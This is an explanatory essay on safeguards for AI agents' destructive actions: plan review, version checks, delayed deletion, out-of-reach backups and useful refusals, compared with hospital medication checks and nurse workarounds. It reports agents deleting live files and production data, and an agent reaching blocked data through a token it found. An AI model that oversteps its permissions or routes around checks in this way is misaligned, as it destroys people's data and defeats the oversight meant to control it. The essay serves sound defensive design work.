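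The same `--dry-run` flag has a weaker setting, `client`, which only prints the request that the user's computer would have sent. The server never receives the request, so it runs none of its checks. Someone who says they "did a dry run" may therefore not have had the request checked by the server.

Users of Terraform, a program made by HashiCorp, describe the servers and databases they want in a configuration file. Terraform compares that description with what already exists and lists the changes needed.

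Railway's dashboard uses a fourth approach, staged changes. As Abdelwahab describes it, a user can add a service or remove a database, but nothing takes effect until the user presses "deploy". Before then, the user can review all the changes and discard individual ones. Railway's dashboard agent stages every destructive operation this way.

| Check | Example | What it tells the reviewer | What it can miss |
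|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | EC2's `DryRun` | Whether the caller may act | A permitted action on the wrong target |
| Simulation | Kubernetes' server-side dry run | Whether the server would accept the request, and the resulting record | Anything that happens after the server stores the record |
| Computed list of changes | Terraform's plan | What Terraform would create, change or delete | Changes that someone makes after the comparison |
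| Staged change | Railway's staged changes | What will change on release | Side effects that the list does not show |

### Terraform's plan and apply

Suppose the theater's agent has to change a setting on the ticket database. With Terraform, the work goes as follows:

1. The agent edits the configuration file.
2. The agent runs `terraform plan -out tfplan`. Terraform reads the current state of the existing resources, compares it with the configuration and saves a list of changes in the file `tfplan`. The database stays as it was.
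3. A reviewer runs `terraform show tfplan` to read the list.
4. Someone runs `terraform apply tfplan`, and Terraform carries out the changes on the list and no others.

The list can reveal that an apparently small edit will delete something. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the user adds a value for a single variable, and the resulting plan reads "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Terraform could not update the resource in place, so it planned to delete it and create another. The tutorial's resource only generates a random name, so deleting it does little harm, but if it were the theater's database, the replacement would be empty.

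Terraform does not ask for further confirmation in step 4. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing the saved plan file as approval. If the user runs `terraform apply` without a saved plan file, Terraform makes a new plan and asks for confirmation, unless the user has added the `-auto-approve` option.

A team can easily lose the benefit of reviewing a Terraform plan if it doesn't save the plan. An unsaved plan is only a forecast, and HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes made in the meantime may alter the final effect. If a reviewer reads an unsaved plan on Monday and the agent runs `terraform apply -auto-approve` on Tuesday, Terraform makes a new plan and executes it without anyone having seen it.

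Terraform checks that a saved plan is still current before applying it. It keeps a record of the resources it manages and gives each new version of the record a higher serial number. A reply on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that a saved plan contains the serial number of the record it started from and an identifier for that series of records. Terraform applies the plan only if both match the latest record exactly.

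Another forum reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* points out that this check can reject a plan when nothing meaningful has changed, because the serial number also rises when someone changes only Terraform's records. The check can also accept an outdated plan, because Terraform's record stays the same if a colleague changes the database through the hosting company's website.

### When a preview becomes a forcing function

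A preview that people can ignore only discourages errors. It becomes a forcing function if the system executes only the exact plan that someone reviewed, and rejects that plan if the underlying state has changed since the review. Even then, this guarantees only that someone approved those changes to the resources in their current state, and the approval may still be a mistake.

For deleting files, a harness could work like this:

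1. The model asks to delete a folder, or all files that match a pattern.
2. The harness expands the request into a list of files. It follows every link to the file's real location and records each file's permanent identifier and version.
3. The harness saves the list where the model can't change it, and shows it to a reviewer.
4. The reviewer approves or rejects that saved list.
5. The harness briefly blocks other changes to those files and compares their current versions with the list. If any version differs, it deletes nothing and goes back to step 2.
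6. The harness deletes the files on the list, by identifier, and then lifts the block.

Suppose the theater's manager asks the agent to clear out `/drafts/2025/`, and approves this list at 10:00:

| File | Identifier | Version at 10:00 | Version at 10:06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `brochure.docx` | `f_410` | 3 | 3 |
| `seating.xlsx` | `f_411` | 7 | 8 |
| `poster.png` | `f_412` | 1 | 1 |

At 10:05 a colleague opens the old seating chart, adapts it for next season and saves it. When the harness compares versions a minute later, `f_411` doesn't match, so the harness deletes none of the three files. The new preview shows that someone edited the chart that morning, and the manager takes the chart off the list.

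If the colleague had instead saved a new file in the folder, the harness would have deleted the three approved files and left the new one alone. A harness that ran the original command, "delete everything in this folder", after approval would have deleted the new file too.

Step 5 needs the block because a separate check leaves a gap before the deletion in which the data can change. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of database operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role, and had a second program change the data in that gap. A separate check just before the write gave no protection against these changes, as 45.5% of writes were unsafe with or without it. The researchers deliberately chose the worst possible timing, so the figure does not estimate how often such collisions happen.

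When the database checked the version as part of the write, no unsafe write got through, but the check also blocked 80% of the cases in which the other program's change was harmless. For example, an update to an audit field raises a record's version without making the planned action any less safe. Zheng and colleagues also tried checking the safety conditions directly, such as whether the data had passed validation. This blocked all the unsafe writes it was designed to stop and none of the harmless cases, but it missed all five hazards that its conditions did not cover.

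For deletion, the version check is usually the better choice, because an unnecessary rejection only makes the reviewer look again, whereas the file can be lost if nobody thought to write the relevant condition. Checking the conditions is better when an action is frequent and easy to reverse, because a safeguard that blocks most harmless cases would stop the work.

The harness has to record the version itself. When Zheng and colleagues used the version number in the model's proposal instead, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. Nearly all of these came from one small model, Phi-4-mini, which miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals. If the wrong number matched the new version, the check passed.

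Text edits also need care about exactly what the reviewer approved. A reviewer who approves "replace line 40" has approved replacing whatever is on line 40 when the edit runs. In Althoubi's tests of 640 code edits, those placed by line number corrupted 99.1% of files when the text had moved by a single line, and they raised no error. Edits that quoted the passage they were replacing failed cleanly when they could not be applied.

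### Files that a path does not show

Previews can also leave out part of an action's effect. After Kubernetes stores a request, separate programs called controllers carry it out, such as by starting the requested software. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, the documentation of a Kubernetes add-on, notes that during a dry run, controllers do not act and Kubernetes contacts no outside systems. A request to run software that doesn't exist can therefore pass. The omission is more dangerous when someone deletes a namespace, a named group of resources. A controller removes everything in the group afterward, so a dry run confirms that the namespace can be deleted but doesn't list the resources that would be deleted with it.

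In September 2026, a developer lost about 48,000 files because of a gap like this in an agent's own script. The developer was using Claude Code on Windows to repair software that analyzes stock-option prices. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The first ten repair jobs went well, and the eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

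Antipov (2026) explains what went wrong in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something", the agent's words to the developer). The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another to delete the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The script followed the junctions and deleted what it found in the live project, leaving the junctions themselves in place.

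The script ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deleted files, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, these figures come from the developer's own analysis in a Reddit post that is no longer online. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

A reviewer could easily have missed this in an ordinary preview. The description "Delete the old mirror" would have matched what the agent was supposed to do. Even a full list of files might have looked right, because a program that treats junctions as folders gives every file behind them a path that begins with the mirror's name. The best clue would have been the total number of files listed, which was more than seven times the number in the mirror, but only a reviewer who knew roughly how big the mirror was would have noticed.

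The second step of the algorithm above closes this gap by finding each file's real location. The harness can then reject any deletion that includes files outside the folder the user approved. In this case it would have found 48,218 files in the live project and stopped, without anyone having to read the list. The script could also have removed each junction as a link without opening it, which would have left the live files intact. A sandbox that blocked the agent's programs from changing the live project would have worked too, but Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run directly on Windows.

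### Who reviews the plan

Even a complete and accurate preview helps only if someone understands it. Terraform marks a replacement with the symbol `-/+`, hides sensitive values, and prints "known after apply" where it can't yet predict a value. An experienced engineer knows that `-/+` beside a database is an emergency. Someone who asked an agent to set up a website may not know this, and even the engineer could miss the symbol in a plan with 200 changes. Frequent previews can also lead people to dismiss them by habit, as nurses did with pump warnings.

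Software can check plans first, leaving human reviewers with fewer to read. Terraform can output a saved plan in a structured format that lists the actions for each change, such as `["delete", "create"]`. A few lines of code can then reject every plan that deletes a database, or send it to a senior engineer, and let routine plans through. This check puts a hard limit on a command's predicted effect, which is much more informative than the command's name.

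An agent that reviews its own plan provides a much weaker check. If it runs both `terraform plan` and `terraform apply tfplan`, it supplies the approval itself, much as it does when it fills in `"confirm": true`. Reading the plan may still help, since an agent that expected a small change may notice "1 to destroy" and stop. But if it has wrongly concluded that nobody needs the database, it will expect to see the deletion.

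Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested put 87% of their proposals in the highest of ten confidence bands, and their confidence was little better than chance at separating safe from unsafe proposals. The models had no access to information about the change that made an action unsafe, so their confidence could not have reflected it.

A developer can enforce the separation with two credentials. The agent's credential lets it read the infrastructure and create plans. A separate program holds the credential for applying them and runs a saved plan only after someone else has approved it.

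Hospitals have a similar separation between the doctor who orders a drug and the pharmacist who reviews the order before releasing it. If software or a locked cabinet withholds the drug until the pharmacist approves, the review is a forcing function for the doctor, though the quality of the review still depends on the pharmacist.

*Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Bates, Cullen and colleagues, 1995) counted medication errors that harmed patients, or could have, at two Boston hospitals. Staff intercepted 48% of the errors made in ordering and none of those made in giving the drug. The 48% includes errors that nurses caught, so pharmacists caught a smaller share. A review before release seems to catch a substantial part of the errors visible in an order, but many get past it.

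Pharmacists may prevent more errors when they know what an order is for. *Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit* (Leape, Cullen and colleagues, 1999) reports that preventable harm from ordering errors fell from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days when a pharmacist joined doctors' rounds in one intensive care unit, while a comparison unit saw no improvement. The pharmacist worked with only one unit, and advised doctors as they made decisions as well as checking the resulting orders. Still, the study suggests that a reviewer should see the user's request and the agent's reason for each deletion, not only a list of file names.

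Most people who review an agent's plan are less equipped to find mistakes than a pharmacist checking an order, who has years of training in the errors it might contain. People often give agents tasks that they could not do themselves, and are then the only ones available to judge the plan.

### Stopping harm that has begun

Some errors will get through every check, so designers also try to limit the damage. For example, the fail-safe pump tubing mentioned earlier has a clamp that stops the flow if a nurse takes the tubing out of the pump without closing it. Without the clamp, gravity could empty the bag into the patient within minutes.

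The clamp can't take back the drug that has already reached the patient. Naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose and protamine can neutralize heparin, but most drugs have no antidote, and even an effective antidote works only if someone recognizes the error soon enough.

Software has an advantage here because it can often hide data before destroying it. With delayed deletion, the system marks data as deleted and hides it, but keeps it recoverable for a fixed period. A user who notices a mistaken deletion within that period can restore everything.

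Until April 2026, a person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API was immediate and final. Abdelwahab writes that the API had always worked this way and that automated programs relied on it to do what they asked. The PocketOS agent used the API, so it did not have the 48-hour undo period.

Delaying a deletion helps only if someone notices the loss before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, possibly before anyone is back at work. Missing customer records will probably lead to complaints within hours, but a missing archive of old contracts may go unnoticed until the next audit. The right delay therefore depends on how often people use the data, and 48 hours is short for data they rarely use.

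The agent must also be unable to end the delay early. An agent told to free up space on a full disk may find that deleting files frees none, because the system is still keeping them, and look for a command that removes them permanently. If its credential permits that command, the delay is only a soft limit that the agent can override. Longer delays increase storage costs and conflict with some legitimate deletions, such as erasing a customer's personal data at their request.

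Delayed deletion protects the data but not the service that uses it. A ticket website stops selling tickets as soon as its database disappears, even if staff can restore the database an hour later.

### Backups out of the agent's reach

A backup can restore data when people discover a loss after the delay has ended, or when an agent has overwritten data instead of deleting it, but only if the agent's error can't damage the backup too. In the junction case, the project's history was in a folder called `.git` inside the project, so the script damaged that too. Git, the version-control program, could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another computer.

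At PocketOS, deleting the volume also made its backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway also keeps backups at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, even for customers who have not set up their own. After the incident, it added a delay before backups are deleted.

The safest arrangement gives the agent's credential no permissions on backups. A separate program, with its own credential and preferably its own account, copies the data and removes old copies on a schedule. If the agent needs to make a backup before a risky change, it can have permission to add a new copy but not to overwrite or delete an existing one. A second copy that continuously syncs with the first is no substitute for a backup, because it will repeat a deletion within seconds.

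Backups also have to work. In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the athletic competition show *The Challenge* lost the finished edit of an entire season weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the program director blamed a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to repeat months of editing.

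According to sources of the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, an AI agent with access to the production server deleted the edit. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", not to AI. A working backup would have saved the edit in either case. Regularly restoring something from a backup shows whether it works. Otherwise, a system that has silently stopped making copies looks the same as a working one until someone needs a copy.

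### Actions that no delay can repair

Nobody can unsend an email that 5,000 people have read. For actions like this, the delay has to come before the action is complete.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that holds back the effects of an agent's whole task until the end. The agent edits a shadow copy of its files, while its messages and requests to outside services wait in an outbox. When the task ends, the harness checks the edits and the outbox together, then either puts everything into effect or discards it all. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself, and only a check of the whole sequence shows that the key may be about to appear in a chat channel.

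Cordon can undo local edits in milliseconds, but it can't roll back anything that has left the outbox. An outbox also doesn't suit requests whose answers the agent needs before it can continue. If an agent has to order a part and then tell the customer when it will arrive, the order must go out before the task is finished.

Once an action is complete, people can only compensate for it, as when a shop refunds a mistaken charge. *POLAR* (2026) describes several agent systems that prepare such compensating steps, an idea from database research of the 1980s. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery steps before the action and shows them to whoever must approve the action. This would be most useful when the recovery steps are poor or missing, because the reviewer then knows that the decision is final.

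| Completed action | What people can still do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An email to the wrong person | Send an apology and ask them to delete it | They may have read or forwarded it |
| A payment to the wrong account | Ask for the money back | The recipient may have spent it |
| A password on a public page | Change the password | Someone may have used it already |
| A false announcement | Send a correction | People may have acted on it |

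If the theater's agent wrongly emails every ticket holder that tonight's performance is off, a correction an hour later will not reach everyone who has made other plans. Holding the message for ten minutes and showing it to the manager would probably keep the mistaken email from going out. But when the performance really is off, some people will travel across town for nothing because of the delay.

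## Workarounds and overrides

Holding every message for ten minutes is a nuisance when the message is correct and urgent, and people who face such a nuisance every day tend to find a way past it. Using a way the designers provided, such as a button that dismisses a warning, is an override, and using any other way is a workaround. An override usually leaves a record, but the record of a workaround can look like normal use.

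### Barcodes on doorframes

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied barcode scanning at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, joined meetings and read override logs. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 causes.

In one workaround, staff printed extra copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them on doorframes, carts or the scanner, or wore them on belt rings. A nurse who scans such a copy gets a match no matter who is in the bed, and the software records that the nurse identified the patient. Other nurses scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet in the dose, or recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it.

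Most causes of the workarounds were mundane. Barcodes were smudged, torn or covered by another label, sometimes one reminding staff to scan the barcode. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Batteries died, and some carts didn't fit through the door of the patient's room. Some nurses did not want to wake a patient to reach a wristband.

The override logs cover one month at four of the hospitals. Staff overrode the barcode check for 10.3% of about 308,000 drug administrations, and the patient check on 4.2% of about 142,000 occasions when a patient received one or more drugs. Missing or unreadable wristbands accounted for about 3,600 of the 6,035 overrides of the patient check, and dead batteries and other equipment failures for about 1,300. Staff recorded that scanning was unnecessary in only a handful of entries, but they chose the reasons themselves and may have avoided that one.

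These percentages do not measure workarounds. When a nurse scans a copy of a barcode on a doorframe, the scan is logged as successful, so staff gave more doses without a real check than the logs show. The scanners were still useful. Over a later year at the same four hospitals, staff apparently responded to 23,828 alerts by changing the drug or patient instead of overriding.

### Workarounds and errors in Dutch hospitals

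van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, tested whether workarounds go with more errors. Observers watched nurses give 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients in four Dutch hospitals. Doses with a workaround were more likely to involve an error, with an adjusted odds ratio of 3.06 (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). If 10% of doses without a workaround had an error, that ratio would mean an error in about 25% of doses with one.

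The association is strong, but it does not show that workarounds caused the errors. Omitted doses, which scanning does little to catch, made up 78% of the errors. A nurse with too many patients might both skip scans and forget doses. In the project's protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (2017), van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues planned to adjust for the hospital, ward, time of day and type of drug, among other things, but not for the number of patients per nurse.

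In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) analyzed the same observations and found workarounds in 63% of doses. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when each nurse had six or more patients as when each had five or fewer, and 3.6 times as high in the late evening round as in the early morning. Nurses' experience made no significant difference, which suggests that beginners' unfamiliarity with the procedure was not the main cause.

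Some of the apparent effect of staffing may come from the software or from local rules, because the analysis did not include the hospital as a factor. Two of the hospitals averaged four or five patients per nurse, the other two averaged six or seven, and each hospital had different software.

Those rules varied considerably. At one hospital, a nurse giving half a tablet scanned the tablet and then a code for "half", while the instructions at two others did not cover half tablets. Some hospitals officially attached the wristbands of short-stay surgical patients to the medication cart. Scanning a barcode on a cart was a workaround in the American study, and it identifies the patient no better when it is official policy.

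### Scans that nobody could have made

Nurses on two wards of a Norwegian hospital did not scan 29% of 884 drugs and 20% of patients' wristbands, according to Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021), in *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*. Of the 259 unscanned drugs, 196 had no barcode, and nurses scanned 91% of the drugs that did have one. The scanner was wired to a laptop on a bulky cart, which nurses often left in the corridor, out of reach of the patient's wrist.

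Scanning still stopped nurses from giving a wrongly dispensed drug to 11 of the 213 patients. The nurses knew they were being watched, and some said they were using the scanner for that reason, so the usual scanning rates were probably lower.

Scanning rates can also fall after a system's launch. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* followed five wards of a London hospital group for 16 months and nearly 614,000 doses. Nurses scanned between 5.6% and 67% of drugs, depending on the ward, and the rate fell over time on four of the five wards. On the remaining ward, a senior nurse ran a campaign that recognized the colleagues who scanned most, and the rate rose from under 20% to over 55%. In another English study, described in Scan4Safety's *Research shows simple feedback dramatically improves NHS staff engagement with barcode scanning*, weekly feedback to ward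 staff raised drug scanning from 15% to 38%. Encouragement helps, but at 38% most drugs still go unscanned, and encouragement can't help when a packet has no barcode.

### The drug cabinet at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a patient waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville asked for something to ease her claustrophobia. A doctor ordered Versed, a brand name of the sedative midazolam. ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* describes what happened next, based on a report by federal inspectors.

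A nurse who was helping out across the unit while training a new colleague went to an electronic drug cabinet to get Versed. The nurse opened the patient's list of drugs and typed "VE", but nothing came up because the cabinet searched by generic name. The nurse then switched to the override, which gives access to drugs without a pharmacist's review, typed "VE" again and took the first drug listed, vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing.

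The nurse injected the drug and left for another task. About half an hour later a hospital transporter found the patient unresponsive. She died the next day, after doctors withdrew life support.

The override was unnecessary. According to the cabinet's records, cited in CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a pharmacist had approved the order for the right drug at 2:49 p.m., and the nurse took out the vecuronium at 2:59. (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare, the US health program for older people.) The right drug was listed in the cabinet under its other name. The nurse needed help finding it, but the override only bypassed the pharmacist's review.

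The cabinet accepted a search of only two letters and released a paralyzing drug with no precaution specific to that drug. The safeguards that did exist all depended on the nurse's attention. The cabinet showed a red warning that the drug should go with an urgent order. The vial contained a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid, and its cap was labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". The nurse read the mixing instructions on the back but never read the name on the front.

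ISMP's recommendations would have acted at different points:

| ISMP's recommendation | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|
| Search brand and generic names together | The patient's own list would have shown Versed, so the nurse would not have needed the override |
| Require five letters for a search | "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium |
| Keep paralyzing drugs in sealed kits or locked-lid pockets | The nurse would have had to open packaging used only for such drugs |
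| Ask whether the patient is on a ventilator | The question might have alerted the nurse, though many cabinets cannot block a drug based on the answer |
| Require a second person for certain overrides | A colleague might have read the name on the vial |
| Scan drugs before giving them, in every area | The scan would have shown that nobody had ordered vecuronium |
| Review overrides every day | None for this patient, but reviewers might have noticed earlier needless overrides |

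The first two work best together, because a longer search term keeps the wrong drug off the screen, but a nurse who still can't find the right one will look elsewhere. After a review that began the following month, Vanderbilt itself removed vecuronium from the cabinet's override list, which replaced a soft limit with a hard one for that drug and that route.

### Who was responsible

Vanderbilt said publicly that a staff member had "bypassed multiple safety mechanisms", according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*. CMS found that the hospital had failed to reduce the risk of fatal medication errors, though CMS's report also quotes a nursing manual under which the nurse is ultimately accountable for the drug given. Prosecutors charged the nurse with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse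 of the lesser charges of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and the judge imposed probation.

ISMP opposed the prosecution, as ECRI's *ISMP calls for a system based response to errors not criminal prosecution* explains. ECRI's *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* argues that punishment cannot prevent unintended errors, and that the threat of it makes staff hide them. The first argument is convincing when someone picks the wrong item from a list, but weaker when someone takes a deliberate shortcut, since people can choose not to take one. The second applies to both cases, because a hospital can't fix a problem that its staff are afraid to report.

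Vanderbilt's description fits only part of what happened. The nurse did miss several warnings, and reading the name on a vial is a basic duty whatever the cabinet's settings. But the hospital had provided the override, and vecuronium was available through it. Convicting the nurse also didn't change the cabinets at other hospitals, where ISMP had found many of the same weaknesses.

### One check on every route

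The cabinet had two routes to the same drugs, and only one included a pharmacist's review. This violates the computer security principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in the same 1975 paper as least privilege. They were also wary of systems that reuse an earlier approval, because permissions can change.

Complete mediation allows an emergency route to be faster than the normal one, but skipping one check doesn't justify skipping the others. For example, a cabinet that has to release a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order can still display a prompt asking whether the patient is or will be on a ventilator.

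Agents, too, sometimes look for another way to reach their goal when a check blocks them. A check inside one tool has limited use if the agent can reach the same data another way, as the PocketOS agent did with a token it found. Railway's old deletion rules had a similar gap, since the 48-hour undo applied to deletions made in the dashboard but not to those made through the API.

The safest place for a check is the resource itself, because every route ends there. But a database usually has no record of what the user asked for, so it can't check whether a deletion fits the task. The database can be set to accept only changes made with a credential that the harness holds and the model can't read. Every change then has to go through the harness, which can compare it with the task. This takes more work than adding a check to one tool, because someone has to find and close the other routes first.

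If a user clicks "always allow" for deletions while clearing out old drafts, the harness should drop that permission when the task ends. Otherwise, next week's task will start with an approval the user gave for a different purpose.

### Making the permitted route easy

Koppel and colleagues conclude that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it". Saltzer and Schroeder argued similarly that people use computer protection correctly only if it is easy to use. The Dutch hospital's code for half a tablet is a good example, because it takes a second to scan and the nurse doesn't have to falsely record a whole tablet.

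For an agent, an easy route is a tool that does what the task needs without a refusal. Suppose an agent has to tidy a shared folder, and every deletion needs the user's approval. A tool that moves files to a recoverable trash folder could run without approval, because anyone can restore the files. The agent can then finish the job without requesting a permanent deletion. This reduces the number of refusals, but experiments are needed to test whether it also makes agents less likely to seek other routes. Permanent deletion still needs the approval check, since an agent may request it by mistake.

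### Refusals with a next step

When the Vanderbilt nurse searched for "VE", the cabinet returned an empty list. The list didn't show whether the drug was out of stock, missing from the order or listed under another name. An agent that receives only "permission denied" is in much the same position, and may treat a deliberate refusal as a fault to fix.

A useful refusal includes the state of the action, the condition that failed and the next permitted step:

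| Situation | Bare response | Response with a next step |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse searches the cabinet for Versed | No results | Versed is a brand name. This patient has an approved order for midazolam. |
| An agent tries to delete the finished March report | Permission denied | File not deleted. This task covers drafts only. To request an exception, use `ask_user`. Otherwise, leave the file and continue. |
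| The theater's agent tries to exceed its daily refund cap | Payment failed | Refund not paid. The daily cap applies, and only a manager can raise it. Put this booking in the manager's queue. |

In the last row, "payment failed" could also describe a network fault, which would make trying again reasonable. The harness should use different messages for faults and refusals, so that an agent retries only after a fault.

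Explaining refusals helped agents slightly in the tests of MetaPermit, but an explanation can reveal too much, such as the environment label the agent failed to give. A refusal should direct the agent to a person or a permitted action without supplying the value that would pass the check.

### Override logs as reports of poor design

Hospitals can use an override log to identify staff who need retraining or problems that need repair. Both approaches helped at the American hospitals, where training made staff more efficient with the scanners and changes to systems and hospital policies reduced several workarounds. After repeated reports of dead batteries, one hospital system replaced the batteries in all its machines. Other log entries resulted from how hospitals stocked drugs. They stocked morphine in 10 mg syringes when the usual dose was 2 mg, so nurses who scanned a syringe correctly still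 had to override an overdose alarm or correct the record.

The reasons staff enter for overrides, however, are often poor evidence of what went wrong. In the American logs, nearly 25,000 of the 31,772 drug overrides recorded only that the barcode would not scan, without indicating whether the barcode or the scanner was at fault. On the London wards, the most common reason became "barcode unreadable", which was also the first choice on the menu. Someone therefore has to watch staff on the ward before deciding what to fix.

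Counting each kind of alert separately also helps, because an overall average would hide which alerts are valuable and which need work. In London, staff changed what they were doing after 82% of alerts about the wrong patient's wristband, but after only 27% of alerts about expired or discontinued orders.

The same analysis works for agents. Suppose the theater's harness blocks any refund larger than the ticket price, and staff override it 50 times in a month. In 48 cases the customer had also paid a $4 booking fee, which the rule ignores. The other two were overpayments that staff approved out of habit. Adding the fee to the rule would remove the 48 false alarms that created the habit. Telling staff to be more careful might catch similar overpayments, but it would leave the false alarms in place.

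To allow such an analysis, a developer can record the proposed action, its target, the condition that failed, the reason given, the person who approved it and the result. ISMP recommends reviewing cabinet overrides daily for individual problems and monthly for trends. The same schedule would suit a heavily used agent.

Logs also omit actions that bypass them. Lichtner, Irnazarow and colleagues (2026), in *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals*, interviewed 19 people, mostly at one English hospital group that used barcodes for implants, equipment and beds, but not for drugs. Some clinicians scanned items only after using them, when a safety alert would come too late. Interviewees also warned that staff might assume the records were complete and wrongly conclude that the hospital had never used an item that nobody had scanned.

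Such gaps are easier to find in software because the resource often keeps its own log. A developer can compare the database's list of deletions with the harness's list of permitted ones. If the database recorded 212 deletions and the harness permitted 209, three bypassed the harness. Hospitals can do something similar by matching the drugs that leave a cabinet with the orders for them.

### A nurse's reason and an agent's

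Nurses who avoid a check often know something that its designers did not consider. A nurse who skips a scan to let an exhausted patient sleep may be right to put rest first. In the English infusion study, Lyons and colleagues recorded nurses who gave fluids before a doctor had prescribed them, because no doctor was available. Others saw that a prescription was inaccurate and gave the right treatment without waiting for someone to change the order. But nurses who mean well and know the patient can still be wrong. One assumed that an unusual antibiotic prescription was a mistake when it was not.

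An agent's reason is more likely to come from misreading the task. Suppose the theater asks an agent to free up disk space, and the harness blocks it from deleting a folder of contracts from 2019. The agent objects that nobody has opened the folder for years. This is true, but the theater may have to keep the contracts for legal reasons that are not in the agent's input. A nurse at the bedside can look at the patient again, whereas the agent is likely to base its objection on the same incomplete information that led it to propose the deletion, so a fluent explanation adds little evidence that the deletion is safe.

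For this reason, a hospital can sensibly let nurses override some checks on their own authority, while an agent should only be able to request an override. The person who decides needs information the agent lacks, such as the theater's rules on keeping contracts. Agents will sometimes be right, as with the booking fee, so the harness should record their objections along with the staff's overrides. If the same objection keeps proving correct, the developer should change the rule instead of letting the agent decide when to ignore it.

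## When a hard stop does harm

A hard stop sometimes blocks a person or agent who is right, which can cause harm. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals that ended early for this reason.

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some went ahead anyway, so Strom's team programmed the ordering software to block orders for the second drug. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because the exception was deliberately inconvenient.

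Starting in August 2006, the team randomly assigned 985 clinicians to the new hard-stop alert and 986 to the existing phone calls. Clinicians in the alert group did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group that would have set off an alert. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

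Four patients in the hard-stop group went without drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after about six months. The board had first rejected the trial because it thought the alert so obviously beneficial that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

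The trial is strong evidence that a hard stop changes what clinicians order, but it does not show whether patients were better off. Nobody established how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar leave open whether preventing them outweighed the delays. The delays were not a fluke, though. The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, and about one in 13 of those patients had a delay or omission linked to the alert. Some patients, including some with HIV, have good reason to take both drugs. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call.

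### Hard stops in other hospitals

Researchers at Yale University reviewed 32 studies of hard stops in electronic health records. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured how hospitals delivered care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Four studies compared hard stops with soft ones, and three favored hard stops. None compared how often the two led to adverse events, so the benefits are much better documented than the harms.

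Ten of the studies reported how users reacted, and three of these found poor acceptance of hard stops. In one, clinicians had to record the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy before they could finish a note. They avoided the template with this requirement, and the purpose appeared in records no more often than before. In another, the researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false values to stay under the threshold for a hard stop. Acceptance was better where hospitals had involved users in designing the hard stops and revised them quickly after complaints.

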